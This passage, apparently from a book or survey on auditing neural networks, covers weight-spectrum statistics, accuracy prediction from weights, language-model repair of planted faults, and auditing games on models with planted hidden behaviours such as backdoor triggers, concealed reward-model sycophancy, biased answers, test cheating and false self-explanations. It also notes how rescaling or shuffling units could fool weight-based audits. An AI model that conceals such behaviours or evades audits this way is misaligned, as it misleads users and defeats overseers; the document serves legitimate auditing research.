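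A developer could write comparable rules for neural networks, such as one that forbids activations above 65,500 or one that requires a face-drawing network to treat left and right alike in every layer. An auditor could check such rules by internal inspection alone, without knowing whether any output was right. The rule about dead code is much harder to transfer, because it relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can trace an individual weight to one. Even the copying head whose output the later layers don't use would be a doubtful case. It runs on every input, and an auditor could call its output unusable only by showing that no permitted input makes the later layers use it.

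Even weights that a network could manage without are in use. Do and colleagues pruned one picture-drawing network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others and retraining the rest. The discarded weights had contributed to the calculation, and the remaining ones needed further training to compensate for their loss. A developer who objected to the surplus would need a rule against redundancy, and would have to decide how much protection against other faults to give up for it.

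## Can weights or activation statistics reveal a fault by themselves?

Many organisations use neural networks that somebody else trained, and they may have little besides the weights if the supplier doesn't release the training data or a test set. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) argue in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* that the weights alone can indicate how good such a network is. Other researchers have proposed statistics of weights and activations as signs of trouble. If one of these statistics worked reliably, an auditor could find faults without knowing what the network was supposed to do.

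### The spectrum of a layer

Martin and colleagues examine one layer at a time. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two units, where the first unit has weights 3 and 0 and the second has weights 4 and 5. As a matrix with one row per unit, this is

*W* = [3, 0; 4, 5]

Multiplying the transpose of *W* (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) by *W* gives

*W*ᵀ*W* = [25, 20; 20, 25]

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 45 and 5. Each measures how strongly the layer amplifies a particular mixture of inputs. If both inputs are 1, the weighted sums are 3 and 9, so the total of the squares rises from 2 to 90, a factor of 45. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the weighted sums are 3 and −1, so the total rises from 2 to 10, a factor of 5.

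A real layer may have thousands of eigenvalues, which together make up its spectrum. WeightWatcher, the software that Martin and colleagues use, fits a power law to the largest ones:

*ρ*(*λ*) ∝ *λ*^−*α*

Here *ρ*(*λ*) is the density of eigenvalues near the value *λ*, and the software picks the starting point of the tail that gives the best fit. The exponent *α* describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. The number of eigenvalues above *λ* is proportional to *λ*^−(*α*−1), so doubling *λ* halves the number when *α* is 2 and cuts it to an eighth when *α* is 4. A small *α* therefore means a heavy tail, with some very large eigenvalues.

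One reason to expect the spectrum to be linked to learning is that the weights are random before training, and mathematicians know what spectrum a large random matrix has. If the matrix is square, nearly all the eigenvalues, divided by the number of rows, lie between 0 and four times the variance of the weights. Eigenvalues far outside that range suggest that training has added structure to the layer. Martin and colleagues expect good training to produce correlations at many scales, and therefore a heavy-tailed spectrum, though they admit that one mechanism may not explain every case.

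*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb. A layer with *α* between 2 and 4 is in good condition, a value below 2 is associated with over-fitting (learning the training examples too closely), and a value above 4 suggests an under-trained, nearly random layer. The cut-offs vary. *SETOL* (2025), for example, treats smaller values as better between 2 and 6.

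An earlier paper by Martin and Mahoney, *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), reports that 70–80% of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 published architectures had an *α* between 2 and 4, and 10–20% had an *α* below 2. The healthy range is thus also the most common one. A layer with an *α* of 8 is unusual among published networks, but calling it faulty requires further evidence. If a value below 2 always meant over-fitting, at least a tenth of the layers in these networks would be over-fitted.

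### How well the spectrum tracks accuracy

Martin and colleagues compared the spectra of published image classifiers with their reported accuracy. Their main measure, weighted alpha, is the average over layers of each layer's *α* times the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. They also tried the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue by itself. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit accounts for, for four series of models.

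| Series | Models | *R*², weighted alpha | *R*², largest eigenvalue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are strong correlations, but three of the series are very short, and in two of them the largest eigenvalue alone gave a stronger correlation than it did with *α*. Models within a series differ largely in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so many quantities that change steadily with depth would correlate well with accuracy. The 19 ResNet-1K models are better evidence for weighted alpha. Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing very different architectures, because typical values of *α* differ between them.

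They went on to analyse hundreds of other models. Their summary of the correlations covers only 108 of more than 400 models, because it leaves out architectures with fewer than five models and those in which the measures did not rise with test error, as the theory predicts they should. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, who would need test results to identify the architectures in which the measures fall as test error rises, when the method is meant to replace those results.

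Martin and colleagues compared two early OpenAI language models with the same architecture to see whether the method can identify a poorly trained model. By their account, OpenAI trained GPT on a deficient data set and GPT2-small on a larger and better one. Some layers of GPT had an *α* as high as 12, while GPT2-small had none above 6, so *α* ranked the two correctly. Weighted alpha got the order wrong, with 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, although a lower value is supposed to be better. Martin and colleagues attribute this to what they call scale collapse, in which the largest eigenvalue is abnormally small in some of GPT's layers. The explanation is plausible, but they already knew which model was better. An auditor who got conflicting results from the two measures on unlabelled models would not know which measure to trust.

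Martin and colleagues also compare a small image classifier before and after compression. The original had two layers with an *α* well above 6, and the compressed version had none. They conclude that the original had at least two under-trained layers and that compression improved them. Yet the original was slightly more accurate, at 91.45% against 91.02%, so judging by accuracy alone would favor the network with the two high-*α* layers.

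Later work gives a better idea of when *α* is informative. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits after replacing a share of the training labels with random ones, at 21 noise levels from none to all. The *α* of one middle layer predicted test accuracy at noise levels left out of the fit with an *R*² of 0.984. No measure of the weights' overall size did better than 0.149.

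Loftus then kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and a penalty on large weights, in 180 combinations. This time *α* reached only 0.167, slightly worse than the 0.219 for the total size of the weights, partly because all these networks worked fairly well, with accuracies from 91.1% to 98.6%, so there was less to predict. But a buyer choosing between commercial models is often also comparing models that all work fairly well. The estimate of *α* also depends on where the tail begins. For one typical network, it ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 as Loftus moved the starting point.

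These results suggest that *α* works best as a detector of corrupted training data. After calibrating it on networks with known noise levels, Loftus used it to estimate that 9% ± 3% of the photographs in a dataset were mislabelled by humans. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) applies WeightWatcher to another specific problem, in which a network learns to solve new examples but loses that ability after much more training.

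Mahoney returned to the subject with other colleagues. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, acknowledge that the spectral measures had no rigorous statistical justification, and derive one that needs only the final layer. At the setting they use for image classifiers, it equals

constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

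and lower values should be better. If our toy layer were a final layer, the arithmetic mean would be 25 and the geometric mean 15, the square root of 45 × 5. The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Across a large set of image classifiers, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. It was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each series, a random ordering would match or beat the Pythia result about one time in eleven and the Qwen result about one time in twenty. The Qwen models also ranged from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, so an auditor could probably have ranked them fairly well by file size.

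Wilson and colleagues found no correlation for vision transformers, or for networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) just before the final layer. The older measures did as poorly on these networks. To track an image classifier during training, Wilson and colleagues chose one of their measure's settings by finding the point of lowest test error, so this use depends on test data.

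### Changing alpha without changing the function

As the earlier ReLU example showed, scaling up a hidden unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match doesn't change any output. Martin and colleagues point out that multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't affect *α*, because every eigenvalue changes by the same factor. Rescaling a single unit can affect *α*, because the eigenvalues can change by different factors. If we multiply only the first unit's weights in the toy layer by 10, the eigenvalues change from 45 and 5 to about 916 and 25, and the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises from 9 to about 37.

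With a slightly artificial layer, we can work out what this does to *α*. Suppose that each hidden unit reads just one input, with its own weight *w*, so that the eigenvalues are the values of *w*². Now multiply each unit's incoming weight by *w*² and divide its outgoing weights by *w*². (If the unit has a bias, a constant added to its sum, multiply that by *w*² too.) No output changes. But the incoming weight is now *w*³, so each eigenvalue *λ* has become *λ*³, and the new exponent is

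*α*′ = 1 + (*α* − 1)/3

A layer that had an *α* of 7, under-trained by the rule of thumb, now has an *α* of 3 and looks healthy. We could give it almost any *α* by choosing other factors.

In an ordinary layer, each unit reads many inputs and the formula no longer holds, but the same freedom exists. The changes also alter the next layer's spectrum, which might then look worse. Even rescaling whole layers changes weighted alpha. Suppose one layer has an *α* of 2 and the next an *α* of 4. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises the first layer's largest eigenvalue by a factor of 100 and lowers the second's by the same factor. With base-10 logarithms, the average for the two layers falls by 2, which looks like an improvement even though the network's behavior hasn't changed.

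This doesn't refute the correlations, because training doesn't normally produce such scalings. But it means that *α* is evidence of how a network was trained, and only indirectly of what the network computes. The inference fails if anyone has rescaled the units after training, whether to deceive an auditor or for an innocent reason.

### Learning to predict accuracy from weights

One can train a program to recognise accurate networks without starting from a theory. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, using four sets of images and thousands of training settings. For each set of images, they trained a program on the weights and test accuracies of 15,000 networks, then used it to predict the accuracy of the rest from their weights.

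The best predictions used only 56 numbers per network, seven statistics for the weights and seven for the biases in each of the four layers. The seven statistics were the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three intermediate percentiles. These predictions had an *R*² between 0.984 and 0.993. Predictions from the training settings alone reached at most 0.935, so the weights contained predictive information that the settings did not.

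Many of these networks had failed to learn at all. The most common accuracy for three of the four image sets was around 10%, which is what guessing achieves with ten categories. Part of the task was therefore to separate failed training runs from successful ones, which can be easy. In one group of networks, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in all the near-chance networks and above 0.1 in all the good ones.

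The predictors transferred fairly well to other image sets, with Kendall's *τ* between 0.60 and 0.80 (1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one). They did less well on much larger networks of another design, where *τ* against test accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.59. A predictor trained on thousands of similar networks is therefore much more useful than one trained only on very different networks.

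Unterthiner and colleagues also rescaled the weights. Multiplying them all by 2, 10 or 100 changed the predicted accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average, but dividing them by 10 or 1,000 changed it by more than 11. They say that neither change affects the real accuracy, but this is exactly true only for networks without biases, and theirs had biases. Still, the program had evidently learned what normally trained networks look like, and a change of scale could distort its predictions.

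Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not show patterns in the model's errors, because accuracy is an aggregate figure. The program that predicts accuracy also has a specification of sorts, since Unterthiner and colleagues trained it on scores from labelled test images.

### Inactive units and neuron coverage

Two networks can have different activations even when their accuracy is the same. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) compares two programs that train a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. One program was probably correct, and the other was the same program with a bug deliberately added. Both produced networks with more than 95% accuracy, and their accuracy curves were indistinguishable.

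Nakajima then counted the hidden units that output zero when the networks processed test images. About 20% were inactive in the network from the correct program, compared with about 60% in the other.

An auditor would hope for evidence like this, where internal inspection finds a defect that accuracy doesn't reveal. But the experiment used one data set and one injected bug, and Nakajima calls for further studies. The 60% also looks suspicious mainly because we can compare it with the other network. A developer who wanted a network that needed little computation might be pleased that most of its units were idle.

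It is also debatable which system has the fault. The training program was faulty because it didn't implement the intended algorithm, but the network it produced met any reasonable accuracy requirement for ordinary digits. Nakajima found a difference in behaviour by also running both programs on slightly distorted training images. Accuracy on ordinary digits then fell by about 0.1 with the correct program and about 0.4 with the buggy one. This is a good test of a training program, but the buyer of a finished network seldom has access to the program.

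Nakajima's count is based on neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a way to judge how thoroughly someone has tested a network:

neuron coverage = activated units / all units

A unit counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Recording which units the tests activate is like the aviation practice of recording which parts of the software's code the tests run. If no test activates a unit, the tests can hardly have shown what it does.

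High coverage is much weaker evidence. Two later studies found it a poor guide to defects: *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019) and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020). One reason is that coverage doesn't record where in its range a unit was active. In the earlier toy case with the flipped bit, the inputs 0, 1 and 3 each activate the only unit, so coverage is 100%, yet none of them reveals the fault.

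Activations are more useful for diagnosis once an auditor has some known failures. *Detecting Deep Neural Network Defects with Data Flow Analysis* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a diagnostic tool called DeepMorph, which requires the training data and a set of misclassified inputs. DeepMorph follows each misclassified input through the layers and compares its path with the typical paths of correctly labelled training examples. It then classifies the likely cause of the error as missing training data, wrong labels or an unsuitable architecture.

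Gu and colleagues injected each defect into four image classifiers. DeepMorph always attributed the largest share of the errors to the true cause, but that share ranged from 48% to 82%. In the 48% case, the researchers had removed layers, and DeepMorph attributed 43% of the errors to missing data. So once labels had shown that a network had failed, its activations gave useful evidence of the cause.

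### Four faults in a brain-signal network

Someone who reads the weights one by one might notice what a summary statistic misses. Frontier language models can now attempt this with small networks. In what researchers call weight-space programming, a model reads a network's weights as text, reasons about what they compute and writes new values. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) tested this in *Mixed Signals* on networks that interpret brain and heart recordings, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two open models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

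The brain-signal network had 2,730 weights and took in electrical signals from 64 electrodes on the scalp. Depending on its training, it distinguished open eyes from closed eyes, left fist movements from right, or movements of both fists from movements of both feet. Varam and colleagues first gave the language models trained networks and asked which of six candidate tasks each network performed. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Given all the weights and the electrode names, Opus was right in 22% of runs, GLM in 33% and DeepSeek in none.

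GLM's 33% probably came from guessing too, because it scored 29% on control networks that had never learned a real task. Opus usually recognised the public data set from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named the task best known from that data set, regardless of the weights. Varam and colleagues cite one more encouraging result, in which a smaller language model correctly identified the game a network played for three of four networks. They also cite critics who object that such tests have used only small networks.

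In the repair experiment, Varam and colleagues damaged a healthy network in one of four ways. They told the language model that the network had a single fault and what its accuracy had been before the damage, but not what the fault was or where. In some runs it worked from the weights alone, while in others it could request up to 30 accuracy scores for its edited network, each on 128 random recordings. They scored each repair by *recovery*, the share of the lost accuracy that it restored.

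| Planted fault | Change to the weights | Change to the layer's eigenvalues | Recovery from weights alone (Opus and DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot filter | one spatial filter multiplied by 20 | yes | 0.94–1.00 |
| Shifted bias | 3 added to one output's bias | none | 0.94–1.00 |
| Swapped outputs | the two outputs exchanged | none | no recovery |
| Mirrored electrodes | left and right electrodes exchanged in every spatial filter | none | no recovery |

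Opus and DeepSeek found and repaired the hot filter and the shifted bias without any feedback, and correctly explained the fault in 83–100% of those runs. GLM recovered 0.49 on one fault and 0.81 on the other. The best conventional method, retraining the network on a little data, recovered 0.54.

No language model could repair the swapped outputs or mirrored electrodes from the weights alone. Given accuracy scores as feedback, Opus restored all of the lost accuracy and DeepSeek nearly all of it. Averaged over all four faults, recovery with feedback was 0.99 for Opus, 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.58 for GLM, against 0.40 for the best conventional method. Even with feedback, no language model correctly named either the swap or the mirroring in more than 17% of runs. The models tried edits and kept those that raised the score, and the resulting changes cancelled the fault.

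The accuracy scores came from labelled recordings, so the feedback served as a test oracle. Opus could use it to repair a fault without diagnosing it. Arachne, the repair tool described earlier, also restored correct outputs by changing weights that may not have caused the problem.

Even the two visible faults stand out only because they differ from what we would expect. The hot filter is 20 times its original size, while its neighbours are still the usual size. But it could be harmless if the following weights were a twentieth of their usual size. A bias of 3 is odd in a network that should choose between two equally common answers. In a typical classifier, though, adding 3 to one output multiplies the odds of that answer by *e*³, or about 20, which would be sensible if that answer were about 20 times as common as the other, as when a network screens for a rare condition.

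### What the weights cannot contain

Simple algebra explains the eigenvalue column in the table. Swapping the two outputs swaps two rows of the final matrix. In the toy layer, this puts the weights 4 and 5 above 3 and 0, and *W*ᵀ*W* is still [25, 20; 20, 25]. Swapping electrodes reorders the columns, which relabels the inputs and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The shifted bias has no effect because biases aren't part of *W*. This network is too small for a good power-law fit, but these three faults would leave *α* exactly the same in a network of any size.

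The layer statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used wouldn't reveal the exchanges either, since a mean or a percentile doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. An accuracy predictor based on those statistics would have to give the healthy network and the one with swapped outputs the same score, even if the first is right 80% of the time and the second is therefore right only 20% of the time.

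A more sophisticated tool might notice the order of the weights, but no tool can determine from the network alone whether it is faulty, because that depends on what its outputs are taken to mean. Suppose two laboratories receive the same file. One takes the first output to mean "eyes open", and the other takes it to mean "eyes closed". If the network is 80% accurate for the first laboratory, it is 20% accurate for the second. An auditor who sees only the file must give both laboratories the same verdict, so will be wrong about one of them, even with complete knowledge of the calculation.

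To detect swapped outputs, an auditor must know what the outputs mean, or have something that depends on their meaning, such as labelled examples. Inspection could then work. For example, closing the eyes strengthens a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second at the back of the head, so an auditor who found that this rhythm raised the output labelled "eyes open" would have good reason to suspect a swap. Varam and colleagues stated the task in their prompts, so the language models' failure on the hidden faults reflects their limited ability as well as the theoretical limit.

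Opus, at least, seems to have had the necessary knowledge of the brain. In another experiment, Varam and colleagues gave it an empty network, the positions of the electrodes and recordings from five people, and asked it to write every weight. Its network for detecting closed eyes used that same rhythm. On 65 new people, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each answer) was 0.834, compared with 0.704 for a network trained in the usual way on five people and 0.806 for one trained on 30. Writing a network for a known purpose was evidently easier than working out the purpose of an existing one.

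Opus's network for left and right fists also shows why restored accuracy doesn't identify a fault. Opus built it symmetrically, so swapping the left and right electrodes reverses its decision, just as swapping its outputs does. If someone swapped the electrodes in such a network, an engineer could restore its original behaviour exactly by swapping the outputs. No behavioural test would then reveal the two swaps, which may or may not count as two faults.

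### A prompt that defined the defect

Varam and colleagues also had the language models look for an unknown problem in a larger network, with 941,189 trainable weights, that diagnosed heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The researchers had planted an artefact in the network's training recordings. The artefact was the hum of mains electricity in one version, a calibration pulse at the start in another, and a filter that removed fine detail in a third. It appeared in 98% of the recordings from patients with a heart attack and 2% of the others, so the network learned to treat it as a sign of a heart attack.

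At an imaginary second hospital, the artefact appeared at random in half of all recordings. Adding or removing it now reversed 75–91% of the network's heart-attack diagnoses. Each language model received recordings from this hospital, with labels for 500 of them, and could run the network up to 30 times.

Opus and GLM identified all three artefacts, and DeepSeek identified two. After Opus and GLM edited the networks, the artefact reversed at most 3% of the networks' diagnoses. In nearly every case, the chance that the network would score a heart-attack recording above one without a heart attack rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86. The edits worked slightly less well than the best conventional repair, but engineers could choose that repair only if they already knew the cause. In a control case with no artefact, where the second hospital simply had sicker patients, none of the language models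 reported one. Each result comes from a single run, and another language model graded the language models' diagnoses.

This is the most impressive result in the study, but the language models were given a description of what to look for. According to their prompt, the network did worse at the second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and relying on anything in the recording that did not come from the heart was a defect. This definition of a defect specifies how the network should reach its answers, and it rules out mains hum as evidence.

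Without it, the verdict would be less obvious. The hum predicted heart attacks extremely well in the training data, so training selected a network that used it. If a hospital recorded its most urgent cases on one old, noisy machine, the hum would be real evidence there, much like the faint patterns that image classifiers use. Most doctors would still object to a diagnosis based on the hum, because the network would fail as soon as somebody replaced the machine. Their objection depends on knowing where hospitals will use the network and what an ECG is for, and neither fact is in the weights.

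### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor sometimes has another kind of reference, an earlier version of the same model. Developers often publish a base model that others fine-tune and release under a new name. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract one set of weights from the other:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

Zhong and Raghunathan then find the directions in which Δ*W* has the strongest effect, using the same mathematics as the spectrum. The eigenvalues of Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W* measure how strongly the *change* acts on different mixtures of inputs, and each large eigenvalue comes with a direction in the layer's output. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They expect these directions to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

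To use them as an alarm, they record how closely the model's activations line up with each direction during ordinary use, and flag any input that falls outside the range seen so far. The rate of false alarms has a simple upper limit. If *n* ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new maximum for a given direction is 1/*n*, and the chance of a new minimum is the same. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

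2*t*/*n*

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate should be lower because many directions probably reach new extremes on the same inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on language models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Without knowing the trigger, the method flagged 93–100% of the triggered responses when it first encountered them, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. But the range widens after each alarm, so an identical prompt might not set off another one. Detection was less consistent in models that developers had trained to forget a topic, ranging from 36% to 95% of questions about that topic.

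Comparison with the base model made detection much more reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Subtracting the base model's weights removes what is mostly ordinary knowledge of language and leaves what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also leaves traces in a model's activations, which auditors can find by comparing them with the base model's.

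The subtraction works only if the units in the two files correspond. If the supplier shuffled the fine-tuned model's hidden units before releasing it, this wouldn't change its outputs, but Δ*W* would consist largely of differences between the weights of unrelated units. An auditor would notice that the change was implausibly large and could try to match the units again.

A difference from the base model also isn't necessarily a fault. Zhong and Raghunathan found signs in three popular models that fine-tuning had emphasised mathematical problem solving, emoji and writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The Midjourney prompts were a surprise, but a developer may well have wanted them. To call them unwanted, an auditor would need to know what the developer had promised or intended. And if the base model already had a backdoor that fine-tuning didn't change, the subtraction would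 remove the evidence of it along with everything else the two models share.

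## How well do internal tools find behaviours planted in language models?

Like Sohn and colleagues with their repair tool, researchers who want to score methods of auditing language models need models with known faults. They train an unwanted behaviour into a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it.

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it. Researchers call the altered models *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. A tool scores well if auditors who have it identify the behaviour more often than auditors who don't.

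Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to aim for whatever a reward model would score highly, whether or not it was good for the user, and to conceal this aim. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the behaviour and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' inspection of internal features, one of several techniques in the game.

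A game with four teams and several techniques is weak evidence about any one technique. It is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh hundreds of times.

### Four ways to read activations

Suppose someone has trained a model to play the word game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says it. An auditor who can read the model's activations might try any of four tools.

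A language model normally converts only its last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The auditor then checks whether "gold" is among the highest-scoring tokens.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features picked from a very large set. A person or another language model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, though the labels can be wrong.

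A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that the auditor adds to the hidden state while the model writes, to push its answers in some direction. The auditor can make one for honesty by subtracting the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones.

An *activation oracle* is a second language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The auditor can ask it for the secret word.

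Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples from ordinary models. They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. On 20 Taboo models, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier tool 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best behavioural method on two of three sets of secrets.

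It can be hard to tell why an oracle succeeds. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have read the text instead. This worry applies less to the Taboo models, because the secret word never appeared in the text.

### Fifty-six models with something to find

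Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on the same models. They started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy invents citations about AI safety, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour or on documents that describe such an assistant. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method. These combinations produced 56 models.

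The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 tool configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions about the planted behaviour. Another language model compared these with the true description, and the agent succeeded if any of them matched. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

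| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tool, text completion, is purely behavioural. The agent supplies the beginning of some ordinary text, without any chat format, and the model continues it. This did not help the agent until a helper model wrote many varied beginnings and ran them all. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying more inputs, which an auditor can do without access to the model's weights.

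The internal tools helped on only one of the four kinds of model. The table gives the average effect of the five tools in percentage points.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against disclosure | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | milder | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | milder | about zero |
| Documents | more effective | −3.5 |
| Conversations | more effective | −3.8 |

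Among the internal tools, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. On the hardest models, in the bottom row, no tool, internal or behavioural, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) soon changed this ranking with a better way to build and apply an honesty vector. On models whose behaviours were planted with documents, an agent with the new tool found the behaviour in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% with the original honesty tool and 42–44% without steering. The original result therefore reflects the particular honesty vector used more than steering in general.

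*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that its method beat every earlier method, behavioural or internal, on AuditBench. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights. Researchers train it on many models with known planted behaviours until each model describes its own behaviour, and then attach it to a new model. Because it learns from planted behaviours, it may well work best on models altered in a similar way. When *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried this method on eight other fine-tuned models, one of them a control with nothing planted, the rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero.

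### Having evidence and using it

On AuditBench, a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent find the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of individual runs suggest several reasons for it.

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it noticed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and then asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. The internal evidence suggested where to look, and ordinary questions confirmed it. (Activation oracles did better still, with 14 wins, and two of the behavioural tools had 15.)

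The same method failed on a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to the cheating, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Those features look like strong evidence to someone who already suspects cheating on tests, but otherwise suggest only that the model knows about programming contests. Agents had a similar problem with behavioural evidence. Summaries of test conversations directly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

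Some tools hurt the agent's performance by suggesting false leads. Under honesty steering, models often falsely reported faults, and the agent used its budget investigating them. The summaries of test conversations had mixed effects. With them, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chat alone, but it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 by chat alone. When the agent read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own.

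Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had text completion without the helper, they never tried it. A more capable agent would probably use its tools better, so some of the low scores may reflect Claude Haiku's limits more than those of the tools.

### Does the tool add anything to asking?

An agent that finds a planted behaviour with an internal tool might have found it without the tool by asking better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a game to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the questions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its colour, year and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these facts.

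Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to give the true reasons for their decisions and another third to give false reasons, citing only facts that the rule ignores. They did not train the rest to explain their decisions.

The auditor saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In most configurations it also saw one tool's output for those ten. One language model proposed a rule from this information, and another applied it to the other 90. Here are the average percentages of correct predictions, each with a margin of about two points.

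| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them was the best method. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the best method was relevance patching, a refined way of estimating how strongly each part of the input influences the decision. Its advantage was larger when less information was available. With only three decisions to go on, it added about ten points in the groups with no explanation or a false one. The logit lens and sparse autoencoder made no reliable difference in any group.

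This may be because the logit lens mostly reflects what a question is about. A model that reads about a red car will have activations related to redness even if colour doesn't affect its decision. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that tools gave to five of the facts about cars. Under the logit lens, which fact was being scored (such as colour or brand) explained 47% of the variation, and whether the hidden rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

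They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

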